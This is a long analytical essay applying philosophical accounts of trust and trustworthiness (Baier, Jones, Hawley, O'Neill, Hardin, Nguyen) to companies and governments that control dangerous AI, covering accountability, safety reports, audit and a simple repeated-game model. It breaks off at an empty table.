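# Trust and trustworthiness in institutions that hold dangerous AI

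## Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, an attitude that one party takes towards another, from trustworthiness, a property of the other party. It adds that the two ideally go together. In practice, people often trust someone who does not deserve it, such as a swindler, or withhold trust from someone who does, such as an honest newcomer.

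The gap between trust and trustworthiness matters wherever an institution holds power over people who cannot watch it closely, and dangerous AI is a rather extreme case. "Dangerous" here means capable enough that misuse or theft of the system, or loss of control over it, could gravely harm people who had no part in building it. The holder of such a system could be a company, a government or perhaps one day an international body. In this report, a holder is a steward if it controls the system and is supposed to use that control for others' benefit as well as its own, whether or not it does.

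Outsiders depend on a steward to develop and run the system safely. They also depend on it to report truthfully what the system can do and what has gone wrong, since they mostly cannot find out for themselves, and not to use the system against them, whether to spy on them or to keep itself in power. Annette Baier explained why such exposure is hard to avoid in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the article that revived philosophers' interest in trust. People need help looking after what they value, and anyone well placed to help is also well placed to do damage, as when engineers who can repair an AI system's safeguards can also remove them.

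### Reliance without trust

To rely on someone to do something is to act on the supposition that she will do it, whatever her reasons. Baier gives the example of a grocery shop where somebody has injected poison into the food. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, perhaps counting on the new security guards to frighten off anyone who would try it again. They still rely on their fellow shoppers not to poison the food, though they no longer trust them.

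For Baier, trust differs from reliance in that someone who trusts can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* recounts a similar example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. If a shelf gives way under a vase, the owner has reason to feel disappointed but not betrayed. The owner would have reason to feel betrayed if a friend had promised to hold the vase and wandered off.

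Much of what outsiders expect from an AI company is reliance in this sense. They expect it to guard its models because theft would give competitors its product, and to file safety reports because a regulator can fine it. *In AI We Trust* gives the parallel case of a sexist employer who acts fairly because of sanctions. His staff can rely on him, but this reliance is not trust. Reliance and trust can also coexist. Baier's customers may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits and also trust him to wish them no harm, at least as long as the wish costs him nothing.

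Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, argues that a person's reasons for behaving well matter in practice, even when the behaviour is the same. A person who complies under threat loses her reason to comply once she finds a way round the threat, whereas someone who accepts trust and sees it as a reason to behave well keeps that reason in a much wider range of circumstances. Simpson acknowledges that relationships built on force can last, as authoritarian regimes do, and that trust is unstable where people lose little by betraying it. Still, a steward's good behaviour today doesn't show the reasons for it, and so doesn't show when it would stop.

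### What trust adds

Some theorists treat trust as little more than reliance. Diego Gambetta, a social scientist, treats it as a probability. On his account, A trusts B when A thinks B is likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, for cooperation to be worth considering. Most philosophers think trust requires something more, but they disagree about what it is.

Baier holds that trust is reliance on another person's goodwill. On her account, people who trust accept that someone could harm them out of ill will or indifference, but do not expect her to. The best-known objection is an example from the philosopher Richard Holton, which Wright (2010) discusses in *Trust and trustworthiness*. An army that raises a white flag trusts the enemy not to shoot, though the two sides may loathe each other. The example is hard for Baier to reject because she had herself offered the white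 flag as a case of trust between enemies. She allowed that the goodwill might be minimal. But Karen Jones, once a defender of the goodwill view, came to think that if goodwill is broad enough to cover benevolence, honesty and conscientiousness, it means only that some positive motive is present. Goodwill is also an odd thing to look for in a company or a ministry. Jones's early work counted firms and government bodies among the things that have wills, but Baier, as Hawley notes in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, conceded that her own account does not easily cover organisations.

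Jones's later view, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, replaces goodwill with responsiveness to other people's dependence. B is trustworthy towards A in some domain if B is competent in that domain and would take the fact that A is counting on her as a compelling reason to act, meaning one that is hard to outweigh but not overriding. This responsiveness may come from friendship or professional conscience, but not from fear. A frightened person responds to the prospect of punishment and uses A's expectations only to predict what will be punished, so A's dependence would no longer move her if the threat were removed. Jones makes the same objection to self-interest, and so rejects the political theorist Russell Hardin's view that the trustworthy party counts the truster's interests among its own because it wants the relationship to continue.

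Festenstein (2020), in *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness*, objects to a wider family of responsiveness accounts, including Jones's earlier one. A tennis player can trust her opponent to play fair while believing that the opponent cares nothing for her interests and would enjoy humiliating her. Jones's later account allows a partial reply, since the opponent may still be responding to what the player is counting on. But this reply fails if the opponent keeps to the rules purely out of respect for the game.

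Hawley defines trust in terms of commitment rather than motive. On her definition, which *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* quotes, A trusts B to do something if A thinks B is committed to doing it and relies on B to keep that commitment. Trustworthiness is then largely a matter of avoiding commitments one doesn't meet, and a person can fail at it without being dishonest. *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence* (Hawley, 2015) describes a nice person who misses her deadlines because she cannot refuse a request, and an equally nice one who overrates his own skill. Where no commitment exists, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. For example, two armed strangers who meet in a lawless desert in the Wild West have promised each other nothing, so if one shoots, he shows many vices but not untrustworthiness.

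Hawley's matching definition of distrust needs at least one repair. A shopper might be sure that an online retailer will keep its promise to deliver by Christmas, but buy from a local store because she likes to support local business. She recognises the retailer's commitment and does not rely on it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts the retailer, which seems wrong. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* proposes that refusing to rely on another party counts as distrust only if the refusal comes from doubts about that party. By the same reasoning, a government that builds its own laboratory for testing AI models does not necessarily distrust the companies that develop them.

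Kelsall (2022), in *'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'*, describes a case in which Charlie keeps John's secret, as he promised, but only because John is rich and worth flattering. Charlie seems trustworthy on Hawley's account because he met his commitment, yet few people would want him as a friend. Kelsall argues that people always trust someone *as* something, and that the relationship determines whether motives matter. John trusted Charlie as a friend, and friends are supposed to care, while other relationships require less.

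The commitment account suits a steward best of the three because a steward is not anyone's friend. People can learn what a company has committed to do without knowing its motives. The account also fits truthful reporting because, as Hawley points out, to assert something is to take responsibility for its truth. A steward that publishes a safety report is therefore committed to the truth of what it says there, whatever its reasons for publishing.

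The desert is the worrying case because it suggests that a steward could avoid the question of trust by promising nothing. Hawley's notion of commitment is broad enough to prevent this, or most of it, since commitments can come from roles and circumstances and can be unwelcome. Festenstein applies the idea to politicians and officials, whose positions bind them to more than they have pledged. A body that takes control of a dangerous system plausibly acquires a commitment not to use it against the public, even if it never says so. What else the role includes is open to argument, and Festenstein thinks such argument is part of what makes trust political. Jones's account is also useful here, because no list of promises will cover every situation a new technology creates. In situations the promises don't cover, outsiders need a steward who treats their dependence as itself a reason to act.

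### A trusts B to do X

Most philosophers treat the three-part form of trust as basic. Hardin writes it as "A trusts B to do X", and Baier as A trusting B with some valued thing C. Others argue that trust between intimates may have only two parts. An infant seems to trust its mother without having any particular task in mind, and nobody analyses Antony's love for Cleopatra as love of her *for* something. This objection has some force for families but little for institutions.

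The question "Do you trust this company?" specifies who is being trusted, but not what they are being trusted to do, and the person trusting is whoever happens to answer. Simpson observes a similar but deliberate gap in a question social surveys have asked for decades, whether "most people can be trusted", which doesn't specify who these people are or what is at stake. High scores are associated with better health and stronger economic growth, but they can't be used to work out what to rely on a particular institution for.

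Whether trust is warranted depends on who is trusting whom, and to do what. An investor may be right to trust an AI company to pursue revenue, and a customer may be right to trust it to keep her conversations private. Neither fact gives a stranger abroad any reason to trust it to hold back a model that could help someone design a pathogen. Competence also varies by task. A company could be excellent at keeping thieves out but poor at judging whether its tests measure anything.

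Different people count on the same person or institution for incompatible things, so its trustworthiness depends partly on who is relying on it. Jones gives the example of a spy who works for a liberation army inside a genocidal enemy's command, and who can be trustworthy to one side only by being untrustworthy to the other. A steward of dangerous AI faces a milder version of this conflict when its investors are counting on an early release and the public is counting on a delay. It cannot be trustworthy to everyone about everything, and calling itself "a trusted company" hides whose expectations it has chosen to meet.

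X also limits what the trusted party may do. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. However kind his intentions, he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, because he took charge of more than the parents had entrusted to him. A steward would be doing the same on a larger scale if it used its system to steer a country's politics towards what it sincerely believed to be a better result.

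### Four combinations

Suppose a company has promised a regulator that it will report any theft of its most dangerous model's weights within three days. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.) The regulator may trust the company to do this and keep no inspectors on site, or it may withhold trust and send inspectors. It can withhold trust without distrusting the company, because distrust requires a judgement that the company is likely to break its promise.

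Suppose first that the company is trustworthy in this matter, meaning that it has the equipment to notice a theft and would report one. If the regulator trusts it, that trust is well placed. The company reports a break-in the next morning, and inspectors who might have been stationed in the building have been doing useful work elsewhere. If the regulator does not trust it, inspectors duplicate the company's own work, and officials who suspect a motive may be slow to act on its warning. Jones regards it as a form of disrespect when prejudice keeps trustworthy people from being trusted, but when the trustworthy party is a company, the more likely loss is time.

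A company can be untrustworthy without lying. Like Hawley's nice person who over-commits, it may have promised to report a theft within three days without keeping the access records that would reveal one. A regulator that trusts this company learns of the theft when the model turns up in someone else's hands, whereas one that withholds trust and sends inspectors who know what to look for has a fair chance of discovering before then that the records are missing.

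A regulator whose trust proves misplaced may have done nothing foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which is rational on the evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object is in fact trustworthy. If a company had filed punctual reports for years but its monitoring had stopped working unnoticed last month, trust in it would be justified but not well-grounded. Someone who trusts on a hunch and happens to be right has well-grounded trust without justification. Mistaken distrust leads to needless inspections, which waste salaries and some goodwill, but mistaken trust can allow a model to be stolen, and no regulator can recover a stolen copy.

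### "Trusted" as engineers use it

Trust has a different meaning in computer security, where a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security of the whole system, and a trustworthy component is one that will not fail. The kernel of an operating system, the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices, is a trusted component of every laptop, even if the owner doesn't know it exists. Calling the kernel trusted means that the laptop's security depends on it, not that it is trustworthy. Engineers prefer to have few trusted components, since each one adds another way for the whole system's security to fail.

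If the carelessness of a steward of dangerous AI, or its decision to use the system as a weapon, could harm a farmer on another continent, then the steward is a trusted component of that farmer's safety. She did not vote for it or buy anything from it. She may think its directors are crooks, or she may not know that it exists. In the latter case she has no attitude towards it and so, in the philosophers' sense, does not trust it. Part of her predicament is what Jones calls "inescapable dependencies", in which people must count on an outcome despite grave doubts. Controlling the system is enough to put the steward in this position, even if nobody has approved it.

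The engineers' usage also brings in the idea that a designer can change how much depends on any one component, a point the philosophical accounts mostly leave aside. When a bank requires two keyholders to open its vault, one dishonest keyholder cannot steal from it alone, even though the rule makes neither of them more honest.

The first question about a steward of dangerous AI is what would make it trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill looks for competence, honesty and reliability, while Hardin looks for an interest in keeping the relationship going. The second question is how far anyone must trust the steward if outsiders can check its work or divide its control.

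## O'Neill: competence, honesty, reliability and evidence outsiders can judge

Onora O'Neill, a Kantian philosopher at Cambridge and member of the House of Lords, thinks that public discussion of trust should start with how people can tell who deserves it. Most of it starts instead with how politicians and professional bodies can win back the public's trust. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, makes this case to a general audience. According to *O'Neill 1*, the University of Cambridge's summary of her influence on public life, she does not directly ask what trust is. Her argument therefore does not depend on whether trust is reliance on goodwill, on responsiveness or on commitment.

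### From trust to evidence

O'Neill starts from the claim that trust is valuable only when it is well placed. Her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* mentions the investors, some of them supposedly canny professionals, who handed billions to the swindler Bernard Madoff. Trusting him ruined them and
 benefited him. Mistrust can be just as badly placed, as when some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it more dangerous than measles. More trust is therefore a poor aim, and O'Neill calls it a stupid one in her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* The sensible aim is more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else.

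To place trust well, people have to judge trustworthiness task by task. O'Neill would trust a teacher she knows to teach a reception class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. Other people's trust is no substitute for this judgement. O'Neill says that 50,000 consumers of a biscuit "jolly well can" be wrong, though advertisers suggest otherwise.

Judging trustworthiness means finding out whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, the three criteria O'Neill gives in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018). A person can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Some of O'Neill's friends are competent and honest but too forgetful to post a letter, and others overrate what they can do. She says she is glad not to have many friends who are competent and reliable but extremely dishonest, or at least not to have spotted one. Forgetfulness soon shows, but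 dishonesty is harder to spot because a dishonest person has to hide it to gain anything from it.

Other people give trust, so an institution cannot rebuild it. It can only be trustworthy and, in O'Neill's words, "provide usable evidence" that it is. Providing this evidence is in effect a fourth requirement, because an institution could be competent, honest and reliable without doing so. Her example is the shop where she buys her socks, which takes them back and refunds her without asking questions. By making itself vulnerable to her, the shop gives her a reason to believe what it says about its socks.

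The conclusion holds for institutions that want trust from people who judge carefully, but it is too strong as a general claim about how to get trust, since Madoff got plenty of it without being trustworthy. The sock shop is also a limited model, because a refund fully compensates the customer, while no holder of a dangerous AI system could fully compensate the victims of an epidemic that its system helped to start. The holder could still make itself vulnerable in smaller ways, such as by agreeing in advance that outside testers may publish whatever they find. Signing such an agreement would be some evidence of trustworthiness, because a company that expected bad findings would have good reason to refuse.

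### Is motivation a missing criterion?

In the 2009 lecture, O'Neill says that people judging a claim or a commitment need evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. The 2013 talk omits motivation from this list.

Wright argues that if trustworthiness is only reliability, there is nothing virtuous about being trustworthy. On Wright's view, it is a virtue because the trusted person could have acted against the truster's wishes, and because she gave weight to the trust placed in her. But if Kelsall is right that the relationship between truster and trusted determines which motives matter, the public does not need to find an AI company's motives admirable.

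Outsiders need to predict what a company will do, and that is hard to do without considering its motives. Suppose a company has delayed three releases after its models failed safety tests, and lost little each time because no competitor was close. A fourth delay would lose it the market. Its record is the same whether it delayed because it cared about the failures or because it had little to lose, but outsiders should expect the fourth delay only if it cared about the failures.

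Competence, honesty and reliability are enough as criteria only if "reliable" means being disposed to keep commitments in circumstances that may yet arise, including tempting ones, and not just having kept them so far. That seems the better meaning, but nobody can judge reliability in this sense without some idea of what motivates the institution. Motivation is therefore part of the evidence, and it matters most where the track record is shortest, as it is for any institution about to hold a system more capable than any before it.

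### What polls measure

In 2007 the polling company Ipsos MORI found that 90% of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. O'Neill thinks such figures are of very little help in deciding whom to trust. Pollsters ask about attitudes to a type of person, but people deciding whether to trust someone have to judge a particular case. Someone may have a low opinion of bank managers but a high opinion of her own bank manager. She may trust her doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack, and when a pollster asks whether she trusts doctors, she has to average these different judgements into one answer.

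A judgement is bad if it ignores the evidence, but attitudes aren't held to the same standard, and people are often suspicious of the trustworthy and credulous towards the untrustworthy. The 90% figure therefore shows that doctors are well regarded, not how truthful they are. O'Neill allows that information about attitudes is useful to political parties, advertisers and campaigners, who want to influence the people who hold them. An AI company that commissions a survey of public trust in it is in much the same position. The results will give the company some information about its reputation, but they won't help the public assess its safeguards.

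In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill looks at what people do rather than what they tell pollsters. Many who say they mistrust water companies still drink tap water, though they could boil it or buy bottled water. She concludes that the supposed crisis of trust is mostly a "culture of suspicion", in which people say they don't trust institutions but continue to trust them. Some of this behaviour may only be reliance, like that of Baier's customers at the poisoned grocery. O'Neill concedes part of this point. She accepts that when people have no choice, their behaviour is equally poor evidence of trust and mistrust, and that nobody can opt out of public harms.

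The gravest risks from AI are public harms in this sense. A person who uses a company's chatbot every day may trust it with recipes, but her use doesn't show whether she trusts the company to guard its most dangerous model, because the theft of that model would put her at risk even if she cancelled her subscription. So a steward can't cite its number of users as evidence that the public trusts its safety work, just as it can't cite a poll as evidence that the work is good.

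### Deception and secrecy

O'Neill disagrees with the many reformers who hope to restore trust by publishing more. She argues that deception is the main threat to trust and that secrecy often does it no harm. Close relatives trust each other without exchanging bank statements, and patients used to tell their doctors more because the doctors kept it confidential. Deception is deliberate, so a passer-by who gives wrong directions in good faith has deceived nobody. A deceiver also exempts himself from a rule that he relies on others to follow.

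Publication removes secrecy but doesn't necessarily remove falsehood. It can add falsehood, since people who know that outsiders will read everything they write may massage the truth, as head teachers do when they write bland references. Readers who receive a mass of unsorted information also can't tell which parts to believe. O'Neill thinks they can judge better if they can trace a specific claim to a specific source and check that source. Socrates mistrusted written texts because a reader could not question them, and she thinks his worry applies even more to press releases and anonymous web pages.

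The distinction between withholding information and deceiving people is convenient for an institution that holds dangerous AI, and mostly right. A laboratory should not publish the questions it uses to test whether a model can help design a pathogen, or exactly how someone got around its safeguards. If O'Neill is right, it can withhold these and remain trustworthy, provided it admits to withholding them and does not misdescribe their contents.

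But secrecy easily turns into deception. Moore (2018) cites a survey, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1961, which suggested that 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would not tell the patient. Some said they feared suicides, though there was no good evidence for this fear. Moore uses the survey to argue that experts often don't trust lay people. It also casts doubt on the idea that patients were right to trust doctors when doctors disclosed less. A patient who hears nothing from his doctor will assume that nothing is seriously wrong, and the doctor knows this. In the same way, a company that keeps quiet about a near-disaster "to avoid panic" deceives the public if people reasonably take its silence to mean that all is well.

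O'Neill does support some kinds of openness. In 2012 she gave evidence to the Leveson Inquiry, a British inquiry into press conduct. According to the University of Cambridge, the inquiry's report endorsed her proposal that journalists should be open about payments they make or receive, the interests of owners and editors, their errors, comments from the public and, with exceptions, their sources. Readers need these facts to decide how far to believe a story, and a story that comes with them has what O'Neill calls assessability. An AI company could publish the equivalent in a few lines, naming the people who paid for a safety test and the earlier claims it has had to correct.

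### The two jobs of accountability

Auditors, inspectors and examiners produce what O'Neill calls second-order information, which is information about how well other people do their first-order tasks. Managers, boards and regulators can use it to reward good conduct and punish bad, and outsiders can use it to decide whom to trust. A good financial audit serves both purposes, because managers fear the consequences if the auditor qualifies their accounts, and investors who can't read a balance sheet can at least find out whether the auditor has done so.

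A system can do one of these jobs and fail at the other. Hospitals ask patients to sign long consent forms meant to hold doctors to account. The doctors are probably trustworthy, and the signature protects them from liability, but many patients cannot understand the forms. O'Neill cites American television dramas in which one doctor shouts to another, "have you consented her?", as though consent were something a doctor does to a patient. She suspects that patients would trust a doctor more if he gave them a short, honest account of the operation, even though that would not satisfy the rules.

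School league tables have the opposite fault. Any parent can read one, but a table that ranks schools by average exam passes assumes that a pass in one subject is worth as much as a pass in any other, which few people believe. Such rankings can also make schools worse by creating what O'Neill calls perverse incentives. In a lecture on assessment, O'Neill (2005) observes that an exam result is only an assessment of a pupil, but once officials use results to reward or penalise teachers and schools, those teachers and schools have reason to get good results by any available means. If one exam board sets easier papers, a school has reason to switch to it even if its syllabus is worse. Similarly, a hospital that has to shorten its waiting list has reason to favour whichever procedures shorten it fastest, whatever the patients' needs.

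She proposes intelligent accountability as an alternative. Institutions would keep some freedom to govern themselves in ways that suit their work, within a framework of financial and other reporting. They would account for their successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to assess the evidence, who would then report their conclusions. The reports would not be wholly standardised, since much of what matters in a school or a hospital is hard to measure.

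O'Neill leaves most of the design open, and in 2009 said only that it would vary by field. But she ruled out giving experts the audit and the public what she called "PR for the punters". Experts' findings have to reach other people in a form they can use. Such a finding is proxy evidence, a usable summary by an expert checker for people who cannot judge the full evidence themselves. The most familiar example is an auditor's clean opinion.

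### Did audit fail?

O'Neill calls it startling that, according to the polls, trust declined during twenty or thirty years of stricter accountability. She says anyone who saw this pattern elsewhere would assume that the remedy was wrong.

The inference is weak. Patients who take more medicine tend to be sicker, but usually because they were already ill. Similarly, governments may well have demanded more audits because trust was already falling. Or auditors may have uncovered misconduct that would once have stayed hidden, in which case some of the lost trust had been misplaced and the audits were doing what O'Neill wants. The polls also don't show what would have happened to trust without the extra audits.

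It is doubtful that trust has declined. O'Neill said in 2013 that polls gave little evidence of a decline, since the British public still mistrusted journalists and politicians and trusted judges and nurses, as it had twenty years earlier. This is hard to reconcile with what she had said four years before. PERITIA's *A crisis of trust?* (2019), from a European research project on trust in experts, reports that general trust had risen slightly over recent decades in much of northern and central Europe and fallen in Mediterranean countries. In Britain, according to Academia Europaea's *Trusting Politicians, Trusting Experts*, reported trust in scientists has been high and generally rising, while trust in politicians has been low for decades. Baghramian and Panizza, in *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust*, also find no drop in overall trust in scientific expertise, though they do see a breakdown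 over particular policies such as vaccination. Ipsos' *Trust the Truth* (2019) warns against assuming that a trend in one country or one type of trust holds for others.

It is also odd that O'Neill, of all people, cites polls as evidence that audit went wrong. If polls measure only attitudes, a fall in reported trust can't show that institutions became less trustworthy, or even that people became worse at judging them. The Reith Lectures contain a more careful version of the argument, which judges the new accountability by its own standards. Its advocates promised that it would restore public trust, and by the polls, the advocates' own measure, it hadn't. This is a fair reply to them, but it shows only that they haven't delivered what they promised, not that audit did harm.

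O'Neill's better evidence is her detail about how particular schemes work, such as the consent form that patients can't read and the ranking that gives schools a reason to pick easier exams. Anyone can see how those schemes go wrong without a poll, but the examples don't show how common such failures are. O'Neill says that research on whether particular forms of accountability improve conduct would be far more useful than surveys of public trust, and far harder to do.

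### Nguyen's stronger objection to transparency

In *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), Nguyen takes up O'Neill's criticism of transparency and argues that she underestimated the damage transparency does. He reads her as worrying only that experts who must explain themselves to the public would invent presentable reasons and otherwise go on as before. He thinks the demand for reasons also changes what experts do.

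Nguyen points out that the public can't assess many of an expert's real reasons. Some take years of training to assess, like the reasons for preferring one climate model to another. Others are hard to put into words, as when a paediatrician sees at a glance that a baby is seriously ill. If experts must justify themselves to people who can't follow such reasons, they will feel pressure to find simpler ones. If oversight is loose, they can make something up for the paperwork. If overseers can check, experts may avoid any action they couldn't defend in simple terms, and in the worst case they adopt the simple measure they are judged by as their own goal. When an American magazine began to rank law schools, administrators at first weighed the rankings against other things they valued. Within a decade, according to research Nguyen cites, most treated a higher ranking as their main aim.

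A measure can look sensible to outsiders and still reward the wrong things. For years, the rating organisation Charity Navigator judged charities largely by how little they spent on running costs, so charities competed for donors by cutting staff they needed. The US State Department rated other countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. Reducing poverty also prevents trafficking, but it leaves fewer traffickers to convict, so a country that succeeded this way would appear to be failing.

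Nguyen supports O'Neill and goes further, though not quite as far as he suggests. O'Neill's remarks on exam boards and waiting lists already describe institutions changing what they do, not just what they write down. But she attributes those changes to targets with funding or penalties attached. Nguyen shows that publishing a measure may be enough by itself to change behavior. For example, many academics watch their citation scores closely even at universities that attach no reward to them.

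He is also less hostile to transparency than his title might suggest. Transparency inhibits skill, but it also exposes corruption and bias, and he thinks that trade is often worth making, especially where the stakes are high and there is good reason to suspect corruption. The stakes, at least, are high for a steward of dangerous AI.

He also argues that transparency does the most harm where experts understand the goal better than the public does, and much less where their expertise is incomplete. His example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and makes sentencing recommendations. Its developers had to choose between different conceptions of fairness, and knowing machine learning does not make someone an expert on fairness. The engineers at an AI company probably know better than the public how to measure what a model can do, and if the public imposed a simple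 measure on them, they might well test the wrong things. But they have no comparable expertise in how large a risk of catastrophe strangers should have to bear. The public is entitled to reasons it can follow on that question, and requiring the engineers to give them does little harm.

Because its judges are experts, intelligent accountability avoids some of Nguyen's criticism, but not all of it. He points out that if one group of experts oversees another and reports to the public, the public must then decide whether to trust the overseers.

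### Questions for an AI steward

For a steward of dangerous AI, each of O'Neill's criteria breaks up into questions about particular tasks.

To judge how competently a company guards a model, outsiders can ask whether it would notice a theft, how quickly, and whether anyone skilled has tried to break in and reported what happened. For its competence in testing, they can ask whether its tests reveal what the model can do when someone works hard to get the worst out of it, or only what it does in response to ordinary requests. They can also ask whether an outside tester has ever found something serious that the company had missed, and what the company changed afterwards.

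The questions about honesty are less comfortable. Does the steward publish results that count against it? Does what it tells the public match what its staff tell the board? Does it say when it has left something out? Did it choose and pay the outside testers, and could it stop them from publishing?

Outsiders can best judge an institution's reliability by whether it kept its commitments when doing so meant giving up something it wanted. A promise to halt development if a model passes some threshold of danger is untested until a model passes it, and an institution that rewrites the threshold shortly beforehand has kept its promise only in a technical sense. Outsiders should also ask whether the commitment would survive a new chief executive, a new minister or a shortage of money.

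The answers to all these questions must be supported by usable evidence. A legislator, a journalist or someone who would bear the risk should be able to find each answer, see who vouches for it, and ask someone independent whether it is true.

### The 200-page safety report

Suppose a company releases a powerful model and a 200-page safety report on the same day. Every sentence in the report is true. On page 140, the company discloses that the model gave dangerous help with 3 of 200 questions about biological weapons.

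To know whether 3 is a reassuring number, she would need to know whether the testers had tried to get round the model's refusals, whether help on the other 197 questions would have mattered, and whether the company had decided what score was too high before it saw the result. The report may contain the answers, but she would need some expertise in biology and software testing to judge them. A company that had run weak tests, or had left out the alarming ones without saying so, could publish a report that looked the same to her. The 200 pages therefore give her almost no help in telling a trustworthy company from an untrustworthy one.

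Nguyen draws a comparison with an economist who puts his spreadsheets on a public server, where anyone can access them and other economists can use them. He adds that even trained overseers often lack the time, so a senator with a doctorate in biology and only half an hour to spare may do no better than anyone else.

The report can still serve the other purpose of accountability. Writing it may force the company to run tests it would have skipped, and specialists elsewhere may find the mistakes. For the general reader, it resembles the consent form. It also protects the people who wrote it in the same way, because they can later say that they disclosed everything.

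A single safety score would be easier to use but probably worse. Like a league table, it would have to combine unlike things, such as a model's skill at breaking into computers and its knowledge of pathogens, and companies would soon learn how to raise it. Opening up the model itself would not solve the problem either. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that transparency about the algorithms governments use can leave citizens dependent on experts, even though it is supposed to empower them. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that an algorithm's ability to show why its decision is correct does more for trustworthiness than access to its inner workings. They are writing about decisions that algorithms make, but much the same seems true of a company's decision to release one. Outsiders have less use for the complete record than for the argument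 that the release was safe enough and a way to check that argument.

*Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* notes that the purpose of a disclosure can determine its audience. A safety report has at least two audiences. Specialists need the full 200 pages, while everyone else needs proxy evidence, which might be a two-page statement by testers who had full access to the model and to the company's records. The testers would state what the company claims, which claims they checked, what they couldn't check, and whether they agree that the model was safe to release. They would sign the statement and answer questions about it.

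Although the reader still can't judge the biology, she can find out who paid the testers, whether the company could have stopped them from publishing, and whether they have ever told a company that its model was not safe to release. If they never have, she may reasonably wonder what would lead them to do so.

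## Hardin: trust as encapsulated interest

Russell Hardin, a political scientist at New York University and Stanford, would look for the answer in the testers' own interests. If AI companies pay most of their fees, the testers have reason to keep AI companies happy. They also have reason to protect the public if a scandal over a model they approved would put them out of business. Hardin thinks that people who trust someone usually believe she has strong reasons of her own to look after their interests.

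In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), his main book on the subject, Hardin describes trust as encapsulated interest. I trust you in some matter because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you an interest of your own in taking my interests in that matter seriously. In his words, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". You may want the relationship because it makes you money, or because of love or friendship. Cook notes in her introduction to the collection *Trust in Society* that mothers and children fit the definition. Someone who helps purely because it is the right thing to do does not, though Cook thinks many apparent cases of pure altruism look more like encapsulated interest on closer analysis.

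### Coinciding interests

Hardin thinks trust requires more than coinciding interests, since two people can want the same thing without either considering the other. A passenger and a pilot both want the plane to land safely, but the pilot would want this just as much if the cabin were empty. Hardin uses the example of Kant's neighbours, who could rely on his daily walk as they relied on a clock. As Faulkner (2017) reports in *The Problem of Trust*, Hardin says they could have trusted Kant to take the walk only if he had their interests at heart in deciding to take it.

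The difference between coinciding and encapsulated interests shows when circumstances change. Suppose a company guards its newest AI model because a thief could sell it to a competitor, while the public wants it guarded because a thief could use it to build a weapon. Two years later, competitors have better models and nobody would pay for the old one, but it is as dangerous as ever. A company whose interest in security merely coincided with the public's will now be tempted to stop paying for guards, but one that wants the public to keep tolerating its business, and believes a theft would end that tolerance, still has a reason to pay them. How a company guards its retired models is therefore better evidence of encapsulated interest than how it guards its latest one.

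### Trust as a belief

For Hardin, to trust someone is just to believe that she is trustworthy, and people cannot believe things at will. A company could pay someone £1,000 to say that its model was safe, and perhaps to use it, but the money would give her no reason to believe that the model was safe. As *From Trust to Trustworthiness* explains his position, a person who trusts for any reason other than evidence makes the same kind of mistake as Pascal, whose wager recommends belief in God for the sake of the reward. A minister who urges the public to trust AI companies because the economy would benefit is asking the public to make this mistake.

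Jones allows that people can trust someone they doubt in the hope of making her trustworthy. Holton's example, which Faulkner (2018) discusses in *Finding Trust in Government*, is a shopkeeper who employs an ex-convict and trusts him with the till. Hardin can reply by distinguishing trusting someone from entrusting something to her. The shopkeeper has decided to entrust the till to his new employee, which he can do at will, without necessarily believing that the money is safe. Regulators are often in the same position. A regulator that lets a company release a powerful model takes a risk, but it need not believe that the company is trustworthy.

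Trust depends on evidence, so two people who know different things about a company can reasonably disagree about whether to trust it. Hardin made this point in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* (1992), where he asks what it makes sense for a particular person to believe given what she knows. A long relationship is one source of such knowledge. Bad experiences early in life can also lower someone's capacity for trust, so that she misses opportunities that would have benefited both sides.

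Hardin also says that he would not trust a fully programmed automaton, though he might come to rely on it. An automaton doesn't weigh his interests against its own, because it has none and makes no choices. An official who only applied fixed rules would be much the same, and citizens could rely on her without considering her motives. But the philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Faulkner quotes, argues that no constitution can restrict office-holders this tightly. However narrowly it defines their tasks, they keep significant discretion, and how they use it depends on what they want.

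### When honouring trust pays

A simple repeated game shows how an interest in a relationship can keep someone honest, and when it no longer will. The game and its numbers are an illustration and do not come from Hardin.

In each round, customers depend on a company. If the company honours their trust, it gains R and the relationship continues. If it betrays them, it gains T, which is larger than R, but the relationship ends and it gains nothing more. The company discounts future gains by a factor of δ per round, where δ is between 0 and 1, so a gain of 1 is worth δ now if it comes in the next round and δ² if it comes in the round after that.

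If the company honours trust in every round, its gains are worth V = R + δR + δ²R + …, without end. Everything after the first R is the same series, starting one round later, so V = R + δV, which gives V = R/(1 − δ). Betrayal is worth T. Honouring trust therefore pays when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T, or equivalently δ ≥ 1 − R/T.

With R = 10 and T = 40, δ must be at least 0.75. At δ = 0.9 the relationship is worth 100, so the company would lose 60 by giving it up for 40. At δ = 0.5 the relationship is worth only 20, so the company would gain more by betrayal.

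| | Company and customers | Government and voters |
|---|---|---|
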